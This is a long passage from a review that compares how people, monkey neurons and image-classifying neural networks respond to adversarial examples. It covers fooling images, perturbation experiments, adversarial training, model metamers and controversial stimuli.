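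|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patterned fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 185 | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| 2 | Same images, machine's first or second choice | 181 | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| 3a | Same images, 48 labels | 161 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| 3b | Same images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 174 | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| 4 | Static, choose one of eight images to match a label | 167 | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
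| 5 | Altered digits, choose among the nine other digits | 164 | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
| 6 | Photographs with a small patch of noise, two labels | 195 | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| 7 | 3D objects with adversarial textures, two labels | 368 | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

The last two columns can give very different impressions. In Experiment 3a, someone who matched the machine on 2 of 48 images counts as above chance, as does someone who matched it on all 48. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of people who guessed without seeing the images would also count as above chance. This method includes half of the people with exactly one match. None of the 335 people in Experiments 3a and 3b matched the machine on even half of the images.

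Some of the experiments have further problems. According to the blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, people in Experiment 5 answered "8" far more often than any other digit, which suggests that many were guessing. The post also points out that the noise patches in Experiment 6 can contain a tiny picture of the target, such as a fish. If people label such an image a fish because they see the small fish, their agreement with the classifier is not evidence that both made the same mistake.

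### How forced choice can produce agreement

People can agree with a machine's labels well above chance without seeing the labeled objects. Suppose 26 of the 48 patterned images contain a clue, such as an orange curve, that fits the machine's label and five of the other 47 labels. The remaining 22 contain no clue, so people guess.

When shown two labels, a person who sees the clue picks the machine's label, or guesses if both labels fit. Their expected agreement with the machine is 94.7% on the 26 images with a clue and 50% on the others, or 74.2% overall. When shown all 48 labels, the person must guess among the six that fit the clue. Expected agreement falls to one in six on the images with a clue and one in 48 on the others, or 10.0% overall.

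These figures match the averages in Experiments 1 and 3 almost exactly, although nobody in the example recognises anything. People could therefore reach 74% agreement when choosing between two labels while knowing little more than an image's colour. The match does not prove that they worked this way, since other assumptions could produce the same averages. AlexNet, by comparison, chose its label from 1,000 possibilities with more than 99% confidence.

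People's answers to individual images suggest a mixture of guessing and recognition. A few images, such as one of a chain-link fence, look like their label. For most of the others, people's answers were spread over many labels. In Experiment 3a, the label people chose most often differed from the machine's for 75% of the images, and the machine's label ranked ninth on average by how often people chose it.

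Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments with 200 people each. In the first, they showed people ten of Zhou and Firestone's images and offered four labels for each. One group chose between the machine's label and three random ones. The other group chose between the machine's label and the names of three objects that shared some visible feature with the image. For a fluorescent orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", these alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

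The other experiments varied the images. For the second, a separate group of 100 people looked at five fooling images from each of ten classes and picked the ones that looked most and least like their class. The third used fooling images made for networks trained on either digits or photographs. The fourth used new static images that AlexNet or ResNet-18 classified with over 99% confidence. The fifth used images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label.

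| Images | Choice | Chance | Agreement | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patterned images | Four labels, three random | 25% | 49.8% | 1.54 |
| Same ten images | Four labels, three that also fit | 25% | 28.5% | 0.30 |
| Most lifelike image of each class | Four labels, three random | 25% | Above chance | 2.01 |
| Least lifelike image of each class | Four labels, three random | 25% | Below chance | 0.99 |
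| Patterned images for a digit network | Ten digits | 10% | Slightly above chance | 0.44 |
| Static for a digit network | Ten digits | 10% | At chance | Not given |
| New static for two photograph networks | Three images | 33.3% | At chance | Not given |
| Images that at least nine networks label alike | Four labels, three random | 25% | Above chance | 1.87 |
| Same images | Four labels, three that also fit | 25% | Below chance | 0.31 |

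People's agreement with the networks fell from 49.8% to 28.5% when only the wrong answers changed, as one would expect if people were using clues to eliminate labels. The second experiment is harder to reconcile with people and networks sharing an idea of what, say, a penguin looks like. People matched the networks' labels well above chance on the most lifelike images and below chance on the least lifelike, although the networks were equally confident about both sets.

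Unlike the others, the last experiment also compared networks with each other. Two networks can disagree about an adversarial example, so disagreement between a person and a network doesn't prove that they work in fundamentally different ways. Two networks picked at random gave these images the same label more than 90% of the time. People chose the networks' label well above chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly below chance when the alternatives also fitted the image. In the second case, people agreed with one another more than with the networks.

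### Zhou and Firestone's side

Firestone reviewed this critique, and the journal *eLife* published the reviews and replies. The longest set of comments, evidently his, responds to an earlier draft that had four of the five experiments.

Firestone's main complaint is that the draft attacked a claim that he and Zhou had not made. Nguyen and colleagues had described their fooling images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" without testing anyone. Zhou and Firestone wanted to refute that description, and Firestone says that Nguyen later told them it might have been an overstatement. He argues that counting how many people show an effect is reasonable for this purpose. If someone claims that a diet has no effect, and 95% of dieters lose weight, the claim is false even if most of them lose only a little.

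He also objects to the choice of labels and images. When researchers pick alternatives that seem to them to fit a picture well, other people will tend to prefer those alternatives too. Zhou and Firestone never claimed that the machine's label would be people's first choice out of 1,000. They had also predicted that the methods for making these images would produce some that people cannot decipher, so it is not surprising that a search found some. He considers the new static images the most interesting part of the critique, because agreement on them was at chance.

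Dujmović and colleagues reply that the original paper also made stronger claims. Its abstract calls human and machine classification "robustly related", and its discussion suggests that adversarial images share "core visual features" with the objects machines report. Dujmović and colleagues accept that human intuition does better than chance in many cases, but attribute this to superficial features and the design of the task. They had first chosen the most and least lifelike images themselves, but in response to the reviews they asked a separate group to choose them.

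Firestone is right that the images are not totally unrecognisable. All eight averages are above chance, and in Experiment 3a the machine's label was among people's five most popular answers for 63% of the images, against about 10% expected by chance. His objection to the alternative labels also applies to the fifth experiment, which the researchers added later. They chose the alternatives in that experiment with the help of names that 20 people had given the images, so the other participants had good reason to prefer those alternatives.

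But these data give little support to the stronger claim that people and networks recognise objects from the same core features. The example with the orange curve needs only one visible clue in about half of the images. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that their participants spontaneously recognised most of the pictures, and they don't expect anyone to see a gibbon in the altered panda.

### Small changes and unlimited time

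Veerabadran and colleagues avoided many of these problems by showing people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. Both versions clearly showed the same object, so people could not choose between them by identifying it. They had as long as they liked to decide which version looked more like, say, a cat. The researchers made the perturbations with six networks and limited them to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255, whereas Elsayed and colleagues had used 32.

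Chance is 50% in each experiment. The preferences in the table are averages over the four budgets, given as 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | The two versions | People | Chose the version the networks favoured | Cohen's d at 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 53% to 55% | 0.18 |
| 3 | Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55% to 57% | 0.20 |
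| 4 | Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards "truck" | 389 | 55% to 57% | 0.18 |

(The researchers also used other classes, such as dogs, birds and bottles.)

In Experiment 2, the attack might make a cat more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. In Experiment 3, people might choose one version because it looks more distorted, though a control experiment suggested that they did not. Experiment 4 rules out both explanations, because the same two pictures appeared with both questions. People were more likely to choose one omelette picture when asked which was more cat-like and the other when asked which was more truck-like. The strangeness of these questions should make answers more random rather than push them in the direction the networks predict.

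This is the best evidence that people are sensitive to some of what an attack adds. Unlike Zhou and Firestone's result, it comes from ordinary photographs with changes of the size that researchers use against networks. Few people misnamed the object when shown a single altered image, even at 16 steps, so the attack influenced their comparisons much more than their labels.

For individual images, people's preferences correlated only weakly with those of a network left out of the attack, with rank correlations between 0.13 and 0.29 across the three experiments. People and the network therefore tended to prefer the same direction, but the strength of the network's preference only weakly predicted the strength of people's.

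Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations made with convolutional networks, which start from small neighbouring patches, with perturbations made with self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of an image. When 396 people chose between the two kinds at 16 steps, they chose the self-attention version 60% to 63% of the time (d = 0.91). Those perturbations contained more edges, often along the contours of the original object, and people's preferences rose slightly with the strength of the edges. The sensitivity that people share with the networks may therefore be, at least in part, a sensitivity to faint contours, which people are known to use. This fits with the outlines that Menn and colleagues found by averaging many perturbations.

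### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do under particular conditions. For example, a good speller wearing thick gloves will type misspelled words, which is a failure of performance rather than competence. Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines in 2020. As Veerabadran and colleagues summarise it, differences in behaviour may reflect limits on how a system can show its knowledge rather than differences in the knowledge itself.

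A network receives exact pixel values, while a person views the image on a screen through eyes with limited resolution and limited sensitivity to contrast. Zhou and Firestone argue that this alone may explain why people don't see a gibbon in the panda image, regardless of how the brain recognises objects.

Dujmović and colleagues answer that the same breeding program produced both images that people could decipher and images that they could not, and that there is no reason to think only the undecipherable ones rely on invisible detail. Other attacks change an object's colour or pose, which people see clearly but ignore. Veerabadran and colleagues' results also limit the argument from eyesight. People responded to changes of 2 steps, so at least some of the perturbation reaches the brain, yet their answers changed very little even at 16 steps.

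The choice of permitted answers matters most for fooling images. People can say that a cloud resembles a dog but doesn't appear to be one, whereas an ordinary classifier has to pick a label. Zhou and Firestone suggest that a network that labels a golden blob "bagel" may be doing what their participants did, choosing the best label available. The noise experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues partly support this, because a digit network made fewer errors when it could reject every class, though most of the errors remained. The argument doesn't explain the error on the altered panda, since "panda" was one of the permitted answers.

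People judged adversarial images a little more like networks do when Elsayed and colleagues gave them less time to look. This suggests that something people do with extra time protects them from being fooled. The researchers suspect that feedback or sideways connections in the visual cortex provide this protection. If they are right, people and the networks in the study differ partly in how they compute, because those networks had no such connections.

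### Attacks that nobody can aim at a person

The most serious imbalance between people and networks in these experiments is that the networks are more exposed to attack. An attacker can follow a network's gradient for as many steps as necessary, but has to guess what will fool a person. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether people with unlimited time are robust or are highly vulnerable to other images that feedforward networks do not help to find.

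The usual reply is that the gap between people and networks is too large for such differences in testing to explain. In Experiment 4 by Veerabadran and colleagues, where chance was 50%, people chose the version the attack favoured on 52% of trials at 2 steps, while a network did so on 85.3%. Inattention cannot account for this gap, because people who were otherwise exactly like the network would have had to answer at random on about 94% of trials to score 52%, and the researchers removed participants who failed simple checks.

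The use of gradients cannot directly explain the gap either, because the perturbations were made using other networks and then transferred to both this network and the people. This makes the comparison much fairer than one between a person and AlexNet under a direct attack.

The comparison between people and the tested network is still uneven, because the network was built for the same kind of task as the networks used in the attack, and perturbations transfer best between similar systems. A low rate of transfer can also hide a serious weakness. For example, one of the deep Bayes classifiers kept most of its accuracy on digits under a transferred attack but almost none under the strongest direct attack. If people resemble that classifier, the 52% figure greatly understates what an attack aimed at human vision could do.

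Researchers can target human perception better by using a network that imitates part of a brain. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who trained a network to match the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to alter images towards a chosen category. Both people and monkeys responded as the network predicted. But the changes were easy to see, so people may have reached some of their answers by reasoning. Other researchers have designed perturbations with robust networks, whose weaknesses may be closer to people's.

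### How far the difference narrows

In experiments, perturbations designed only to fool networks shift people's choices in the intended direction, even when the changes are tiny and people have plenty of time. The perturbations are therefore not pure noise to people. Anyone who claims that people and networks share no sensitivities would have to explain why the omelette altered towards "cat" looks slightly more cat-like to people.

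These experiments suggest that people and networks differ less in the features they detect than in the answers they give. An adversarial perturbation changes a network's label for a picture that people still name correctly, and people show sensitivity to the perturbation only when the question excludes the obvious answer. Veerabadran and colleagues describe the original object as the dominant signal and the perturbation as a subordinate one. If so, people and networks may detect some of the same faint patterns but weight them very differently. That is still a large difference in how they decide, since the weight determines whether the answer is "bus" or "ostrich".

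This difference in weight is not necessarily permanent or unique to artificial networks. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which larger training sets, training on several tasks at once, and recurrent connections each made networks more robust. Current evidence supports a large gap between people and networks under transferred attacks, but it cannot show how large the gap would be if attacks were tailored to people as closely as they are to networks.

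## Comparisons of robust classifiers with human and monkey vision

If networks misclassify adversarial examples because they decide differently from people, a network that resists such examples might decide more like people do. Researchers have tested this by taking the same network design with and without adversarial training and comparing both versions with people's answers and with recordings from monkeys' brains.

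### The adversarial-training objective

Adversarial training replaces the average loss on the training images with the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget:

choose θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

If the allowed perturbations include the one that changes the classifier's label to "gibbon", the panda photograph's loss is at least 4.96 instead of 0.55, so fixing that failure matters much more.

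Researchers cannot compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so they approximate it with a few steps of PGD on each training image, then update the weights using the altered images. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used seven steps per image to train a ResNet-50 with an L2 budget of 3, which took about eight days on four A100 GPUs.

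Huang and colleagues (2026) reported a robust accuracy of 72.03% on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which is among the highest published figures. ImageNet is harder, and researchers usually test it with half that budget. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Swin-L, one of the 24 highest-ranked networks on RobustBench in February 2025. Swin-L labels 79.7% of clean images correctly and 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255, so even a leading robust classifier fails on more than a third of attacked images.

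### Perturbations that change what people report

Perturbations designed with ordinary networks barely affect which object people name. Gaziv and colleagues tried robust networks as well, using four versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They used each version to alter photographs of nine kinds of animal, either to make the network misclassify them or to make it produce a chosen label. People saw an altered photograph for 200 milliseconds, then picked one of the nine labels with no time limit.

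Image changes computed using the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers, even with an L2 budget of 30. With the same budget, changes computed using the robust network trained at a budget of 3 led people to give an answer other than the original label about 90% of the time. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. The results varied little across viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

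To compare people with networks fairly, Gaziv and colleagues also showed the images to a second robust network, trained the same way from a different random start. The changes to the images had to be about twice as large for people as for this network to cause the same error rate. The gap was far wider for ordinary networks, so adversarial training removed most of it.

An L2 change of 30 is large, however, amounting to about 20 steps out of 255 for a typical pixel value. Gaziv and colleagues call it small because two ImageNet photographs typically lie about 130 apart, and because people's answers withstand random changes of this size. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, point out that if changes above 20 are allowed, anyone can fool people without a model by pasting in a picture of the target.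 If two whole photographs differ by 130, a change of 30 is enough to replace about 5% of the area, a square about 52 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide.

As a control, Gaziv and colleagues blended each photograph with one from the target class, which had no effect within the perturbation budget. But blending spreads the change thinly over the whole picture, so this control doesn't show that the robust network's changes worked better than pasting in part of a target-class photograph would. Having people choose from a list of nine labels may also have inflated their agreement with the network. When the attack started from random noise, people chose the target class 70% of the time, although the images for some classes often looked unconvincing.

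The experiment shows that people and robust networks respond to many of the same changes. The altered pictures are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because if nine in ten people change their answer, the picture has lost its original human label. The experiment also partly answers the worry that nobody can design an attack against a person, since a robust network predicts human weaknesses much better than an ordinary one does. Gaziv and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because smaller changes might change people's answers if they were generated with a model closer to human vision.

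### Model metamers

Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system treats as the same. They reveal changes that the system ignores, whereas adversarial examples reveal changes that it reacts to when it should not. The word comes from colour vision, where a mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light. To make a model metamer, researchers adjust an image until it produces nearly the same internal activations in a network as a natural photograph. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt their training images in much the same way. If people recognise the metamer as the original object, the network and people ignore some of the same differences.

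Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that people and networks often ignore different features of an image. Adversarial training makes it easier for people to recognise a network's metamers, which are images the network processes almost identically to a natural image. But Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) report in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* that robustness alone does not predict how recognisable a model's metamers are.

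Reznik and colleagues note that other networks also tended to fail to recognise the metamers that people could not recognise. Suppose one network responds to a patch of coloured static exactly as it does to a photograph of a dog, but neither people nor a second network recognise a dog in the static. The first network's failure to distinguish the two images is then specific to that network, rather than a general difference between networks and people.

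### Attacks on neurons in a monkey's brain

Guo and colleagues tested whether brain cells are as hard to disturb as people's answers suggest. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. It corresponds loosely to a network's last hidden layer. For each of 21 recording sites, they estimated

s(ε) = average over images of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ]

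where r is the site's response. They divided s by the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary photographs, which allowed a comparison with the units of a network.

The researchers could not compute gradients for the neurons, so they built a model of them. They started with a robust ResNet-50, used it to design a different attack for each recording site, and showed the clean and altered photographs to a monkey for 100 milliseconds each. They then retrained the model on the recorded responses and designed new attacks. Between the second and sixth days of recording, the effect of the smallest changes to the photographs grew 2.7-fold.

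The recording sites in monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex were about ten times less sensitive to adversarial perturbations than the units of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than those of two adversarially trained networks. The attacks on the networks used exact gradients, while those on the monkey neurons relied on an imperfect model, so the neurons' true sensitivity could only be higher than measured.

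One site responded strongly to pressure gauges and weakly to dogs. An L2 change of 2.5, which alters a typical pixel value by less than two steps out of 255, made it respond to a picture of a dog as strongly as it normally did to its preferred images. With a change of 10, sites fired about 310 times per second on average, compared with 216 for their preferred categories, though the altered pictures usually did not look like those categories. In a separate test with a change of 1, people could tell whether two pictures were identical only 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

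Guo and colleagues asked how primate vision can seem so robust if its neurons are so easily disturbed. They suggested that monkeys' object recognition might not be robust after all, or that the brain might correct errors by combining the responses of many neurons. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) reply in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* that there is no paradox, because a system can be robust even when none of its individual neurons is. The puzzle would arise only if a few neurons determined the category.

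For example, suppose a decision depends on the sum of the responses of 1,000 neurons that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The sum has a standard deviation of about 32. An attack that changes only one neuron's response by 3 shifts the sum by less than a tenth of that standard deviation. An attack aimed at the sum could push many neurons slightly in the same direction, so that small changes add up as they do in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. Guo and colleagues attacked one site at a time and did not have the monkey report what it saw. Lonnqvist and colleagues only assume that the monkey was not fooled.

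The recordings therefore weaken the argument that brains must be built from more stable parts than networks, but they don't show whether monkeys themselves are as easy to fool as robust networks.

### Which images look alike to monkeys and networks

Qian and colleagues compared networks with monkeys on unperturbed images. Two observers can both label every car and plane correctly but disagree about which cars look most like planes. To measure such disagreement, they used the activity of 100 neurons in each of two monkeys, from IT and an earlier area called V4, while the monkeys viewed 3,200 images of eight kinds of object. For each pair of classes, they found the direction in the neural activity that best separates the two. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable. They did the same with the last hidden layer of each network, then correlated the decision variables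 of two observers across images of the same class.

Noisy recordings lower such a correlation even if the observers agree perfectly. Qian and colleagues therefore split each observer's neurons or units into two halves and computed

corrected correlation = correlation between observers / correlation between halves of the same observer

If two observers correlate at 0.30 and the halves at 0.60, the corrected figure is 0.50.

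| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary ImageNet networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks more like one another but no more like the monkeys. Among the ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy resembled the monkeys less. The comparison used only two monkeys, and Qian and colleagues caution that chairs and boats may not mean the same thing to monkeys as they do to people.

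This result is compatible with Guo and colleagues' result. Guo and colleagues measured how far a response moves when an image changes slightly, whatever the direction of the change, while Qian and colleagues measured whether two observers put different images in the same order. Two observers can both respond to small changes in an image and still put a set of images in different orders.

Guo and colleagues chose a robust ResNet-50 as their starting model because it matched IT best on three separate measures, a result that is harder to reconcile. One measure was how well a weighted combination of the network's features predicts each neuron's response, with the weights chosen to fit the neurons. A decision variable instead uses the weights that best separate two classes. A robust network may therefore contain much of the information that IT neurons carry but weight it differently when telling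 a car from a plane. The studies also used different layers, since Guo and colleagues' best match came before the last hidden layer. Lonnqvist and colleagues also warn that recordings from so few neurons may miss much of what the whole population encodes.

### Controversial stimuli

Two accurate networks both label most ordinary photographs correctly, so these photographs can't show which network is more like people. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, therefore made images on which two models confidently disagree, and asked people what they saw. Whatever people answer, at least one model must disagree with them. Unlike an ordinary attack, this method requires no assumption about how far an image can change before people label it differently.

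To find an image that model A calls a 7 and model B calls a 3, they started from random noise and followed the gradient to raise

c(x) = min{ p_A(7|x), 1 − p_A(3|x), p_B(3|x), 1 − p_B(7|x) }

Suppose model A gives "7" a probability of 90% and "3" 5%, while model B gives "3" 80% and "7" 10%. The score is the smallest of 0.90, 0.95 (1 − 0.05), 0.80 and 0.90 (1 − 0.10), which is 0.80. Golan and colleagues looked for images that scored at least 0.75. They gave every model a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so a model could assign high probabilities to several digits in an image or to none.

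Thirty people rated how likely each digit from 0 to 9 was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary MNIST images. The researchers correlated these ratings with the outputs of nine models. The analysis-by-synthesis model, the generative classifier by Schott and colleagues, predicted the ratings best. The next best were a very simple generative model, a network variant that scores digits by how well it can reconstruct them, and a network adversarially trained with an L2 budget. The other discriminative networks did worse.

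When two ordinary discriminative networks disagreed about an image, it usually looked meaningless to people. Training one network on many non-digit images did not change this. Golan and colleagues also tested whether the generative model did better only because it has a separate network for each digit, but using ten small discriminative networks, one per digit, brought no improvement.

For CIFAR-10, 60 people rated ordinary photographs and controversial images made from seven models. JEM-20, a version of the joint model of images and labels (JEM), predicted their ratings best, followed by two adversarially trained networks. But JEM-20 and the adversarially trained networks did not differ significantly on the controversial images alone. The simple generative model that had done well on digits came last.

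Unlike the attack experiments, these results give some support to the argument from discriminative training. JEM did badly in the 2024 test with transferred attacks, so a model can predict people's judgments relatively well and still be vulnerable to attack. But the generative models' advantage depended on the choice of images. On ordinary digits and photographs, some discriminative networks predicted people's judgments better than the winning models did. The generative models may have gained mainly by rejecting images that people also found meaningless. No model came close to the human noise ceiling, which is how accurately other people's ratings predict a person's ratings.

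### Robust ImageNet classifiers compared with people

Golan and colleagues generated images to make two robust networks disagree, but people often could not recognise the images. Such images are of little use for comparing where people and networks place the boundary between, for example, lions and dogs. Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by searching only among pictures that an image generator, BigGAN, can produce. These pictures can look odd, but they contain forms that resemble objects.

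The researchers chose four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, which make six pairs, and eight classes: two dissimilar mammals (a golden retriever and a lion), a bird, a frog and four vehicles. For each pair of networks and each ordered pair of classes A and B, they searched for an image x that minimises

−ln p₁(A|x) − ln p₂(B|x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. The search adjusted 128 numbers that control the generator's picture and two that set the mixture of classes. It used an evolutionary method that tries 22 candidates at a time and moves towards the best, so it needed no gradients and a misleading gradient could not have hidden any disagreements. Keeping the three most controversial images for each of the 336 combinations gave 1,008 images.

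The researchers excluded four people for careless answers, which left sixty. Each person judged 168 images without a time limit, choosing between the two classes and saying whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each image.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy, budget 4/255 | Agreement with people on images targeting it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
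| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% (47.3% to 55.3%) |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% (46.7% to 54.8%) |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% (45.3% to 53.3%) |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% (44.5% to 52.4%) |

The networks predicted people's choices no better than chance (50%), while the majority answer of the other nine people who saw an image predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Ambiguous images can't explain the gap, because the networks matched people on only 45.3% to 54.5% of the images where all ten agreed, and 48.0% to 52.6% where people said they were certain.

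Reznik and colleagues also used a score that gives more weight to confident answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. ResNet-101 scored 0.102 and ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148, both significantly above zero. The other two networks' scores did not differ significantly from zero. Some weak agreement therefore remained in how strongly two of the networks preferred one class.

This is a harsh test because the search looks for a network's mistakes, so even a network that agrees with people on nearly all images will do badly on the ones it finds. Reznik and colleagues checked that a score of 50% was not inevitable. For each of the four networks in turn, they pretended that the network gave the exact probabilities with which people choose each class, and generated artificial answers with as much disagreement as real people show. The network behind the answers then scored between 85.5% and 87.9%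 on the images that targeted it.

The check shows that any one network could have scored well, but not that all four could. On every targeted image the two networks give opposite answers, so each person agrees with exactly one of them. The average over the four networks must therefore be 50%, as it is in the table. If one had scored 86%, the other three would have averaged 38%. The near-equal scores show that none of the four is clearly closer to people than the rest, but not how far all four are from people, since four excellent networks with rare, unrelated mistakes could produce the same scores.

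Networks that an image did not target give better evidence of the size of the gap. On images made for pairs of the other three networks, each of the four agreed with people between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues then tested 17 other robust networks from RobustBench that had not been used to make the images. Their agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, with an average of 67.3%. Two people who saw the same image agreed 81.3% of the time, while any two of the 17 networks agreed with each other 67.2% of the time on average. More robust networks did not agree measurably more with people.

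Even these figures come from images selected in a way that puts the networks at a disadvantage. Two robust classifiers disagree on every image, so at least one of them usually disagrees with most people, and other networks trained in similar ways may make the same mistake. Nobody chose images to make people disagree with one another, because researchers lack the access to people that this would require. The study also included no networks trained without adversarial training, so it can't show whether adversarial training made these classifiers' decisions more like people's.

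Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared people's and models' errors on photographs degraded in standard ways, such as by blurring or lower contrast, rather than on images found by searching for disagreements. They grouped the photographs by how much the damage reduced people's accuracy. No model's errors overlapped with people's as much as people's errors overlapped with one another, although some models came close in how often they chose the same wrong label as people. The models differed in design and training data, and the study was not a test of robust classifiers.

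Qian and colleagues show that error overlap also depends on accuracy, so it needs to be interpreted with some care. If two observers' accuracies differ by d, their error consistency κ can be at most (1 − d)²/(1 + d²). For a difference of 30 percentage points, the maximum is 0.45, however similar their decisions are in other ways.

Gaziv and colleagues' results and Reznik and colleagues' can both be right. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to the training photographs. A budget of 4/255 allows an L2 change of at most about 6, while two photographs are typically about 130 apart. In most of the space between them, the training objective doesn't specify where one class should end and another begin. Changing a cat photograph to raise a robust network's "dog" score can produce an image that people also find dog-like, but the network and people may switch from "cat" to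 "dog" at different points along the way.

Reznik and colleagues suggest that generative objectives might guide networks in those regions, partly because diffusion classifiers make errors similar to people's. However, they did not test generative classifiers on their images.

### Changes that people see and networks ignore

A network can also err by keeping its answer when it should change it. Goodfellow's handwritten 4 and 9 are 2.83 apart in the L2 norm. A classifier that is guaranteed to give the same answer everywhere within a distance of 3 of that 4 is perfectly robust around the image by the usual definition, but it must also wrongly classify the 9 as a 4.

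In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that led people to label them differently but left the classifier's answer the same. The changes worked against leading adversarially trained networks, and even against networks with a mathematical guarantee of robustness to changes of that size. These networks kept their original label, as guaranteed, even though it was no longer correct.

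They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples make this opposite failure worse. They attribute this to features in standard datasets that predict the label and are more robust than they should be. A classifier can rely on such a feature and ignore a change that turns one digit into another. Adversarial training therefore makes a network more like people only while the perturbation budget is smaller than the changes that matter to people. No single budget suits every image, because some images need a much smaller change than others to become a different digit.

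Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied much larger changes. His attack reverses the usual constraints by requiring the altered image to be at least a set distance from the original while the network keeps its correct label. It lowers the loss for that label and pushes the image away whenever it comes too close to the original. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 kept the original label on all the altered images with almost 100% confidence, even when they had become coloured noise.

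In a small pilot, five people tried to name the objects. They were right 88% of the time at an L2 distance of 2.5, 63% at 5, 37% at 8 and 8% at 16, where they usually answered that they could not tell. The 8% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 12 judgments, but the fall in accuracy is too large to be due to chance. Random noise of the same size reduced people's accuracy to 5%, so the attack did not exploit a special weakness in human vision. The network's confidence in an image that has lost nearly everything people use to recognize objects is the result that needs explaining.

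Adversarial training did not help. A network with 45% robust accuracy under PGD still did not change its label for any image at the largest distance. These images, like fooling images, are too far from any photograph for the training objective to constrain how the network classifies them.

As with metamers, other networks often failed to recognise the altered images that the first network still classified correctly. A second CIFAR-10 network, VGG-11, gave the original label to only 48.5% of the most altered images. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the share that a second network still labelled correctly fell to 1% and then to zero as the changes grew.
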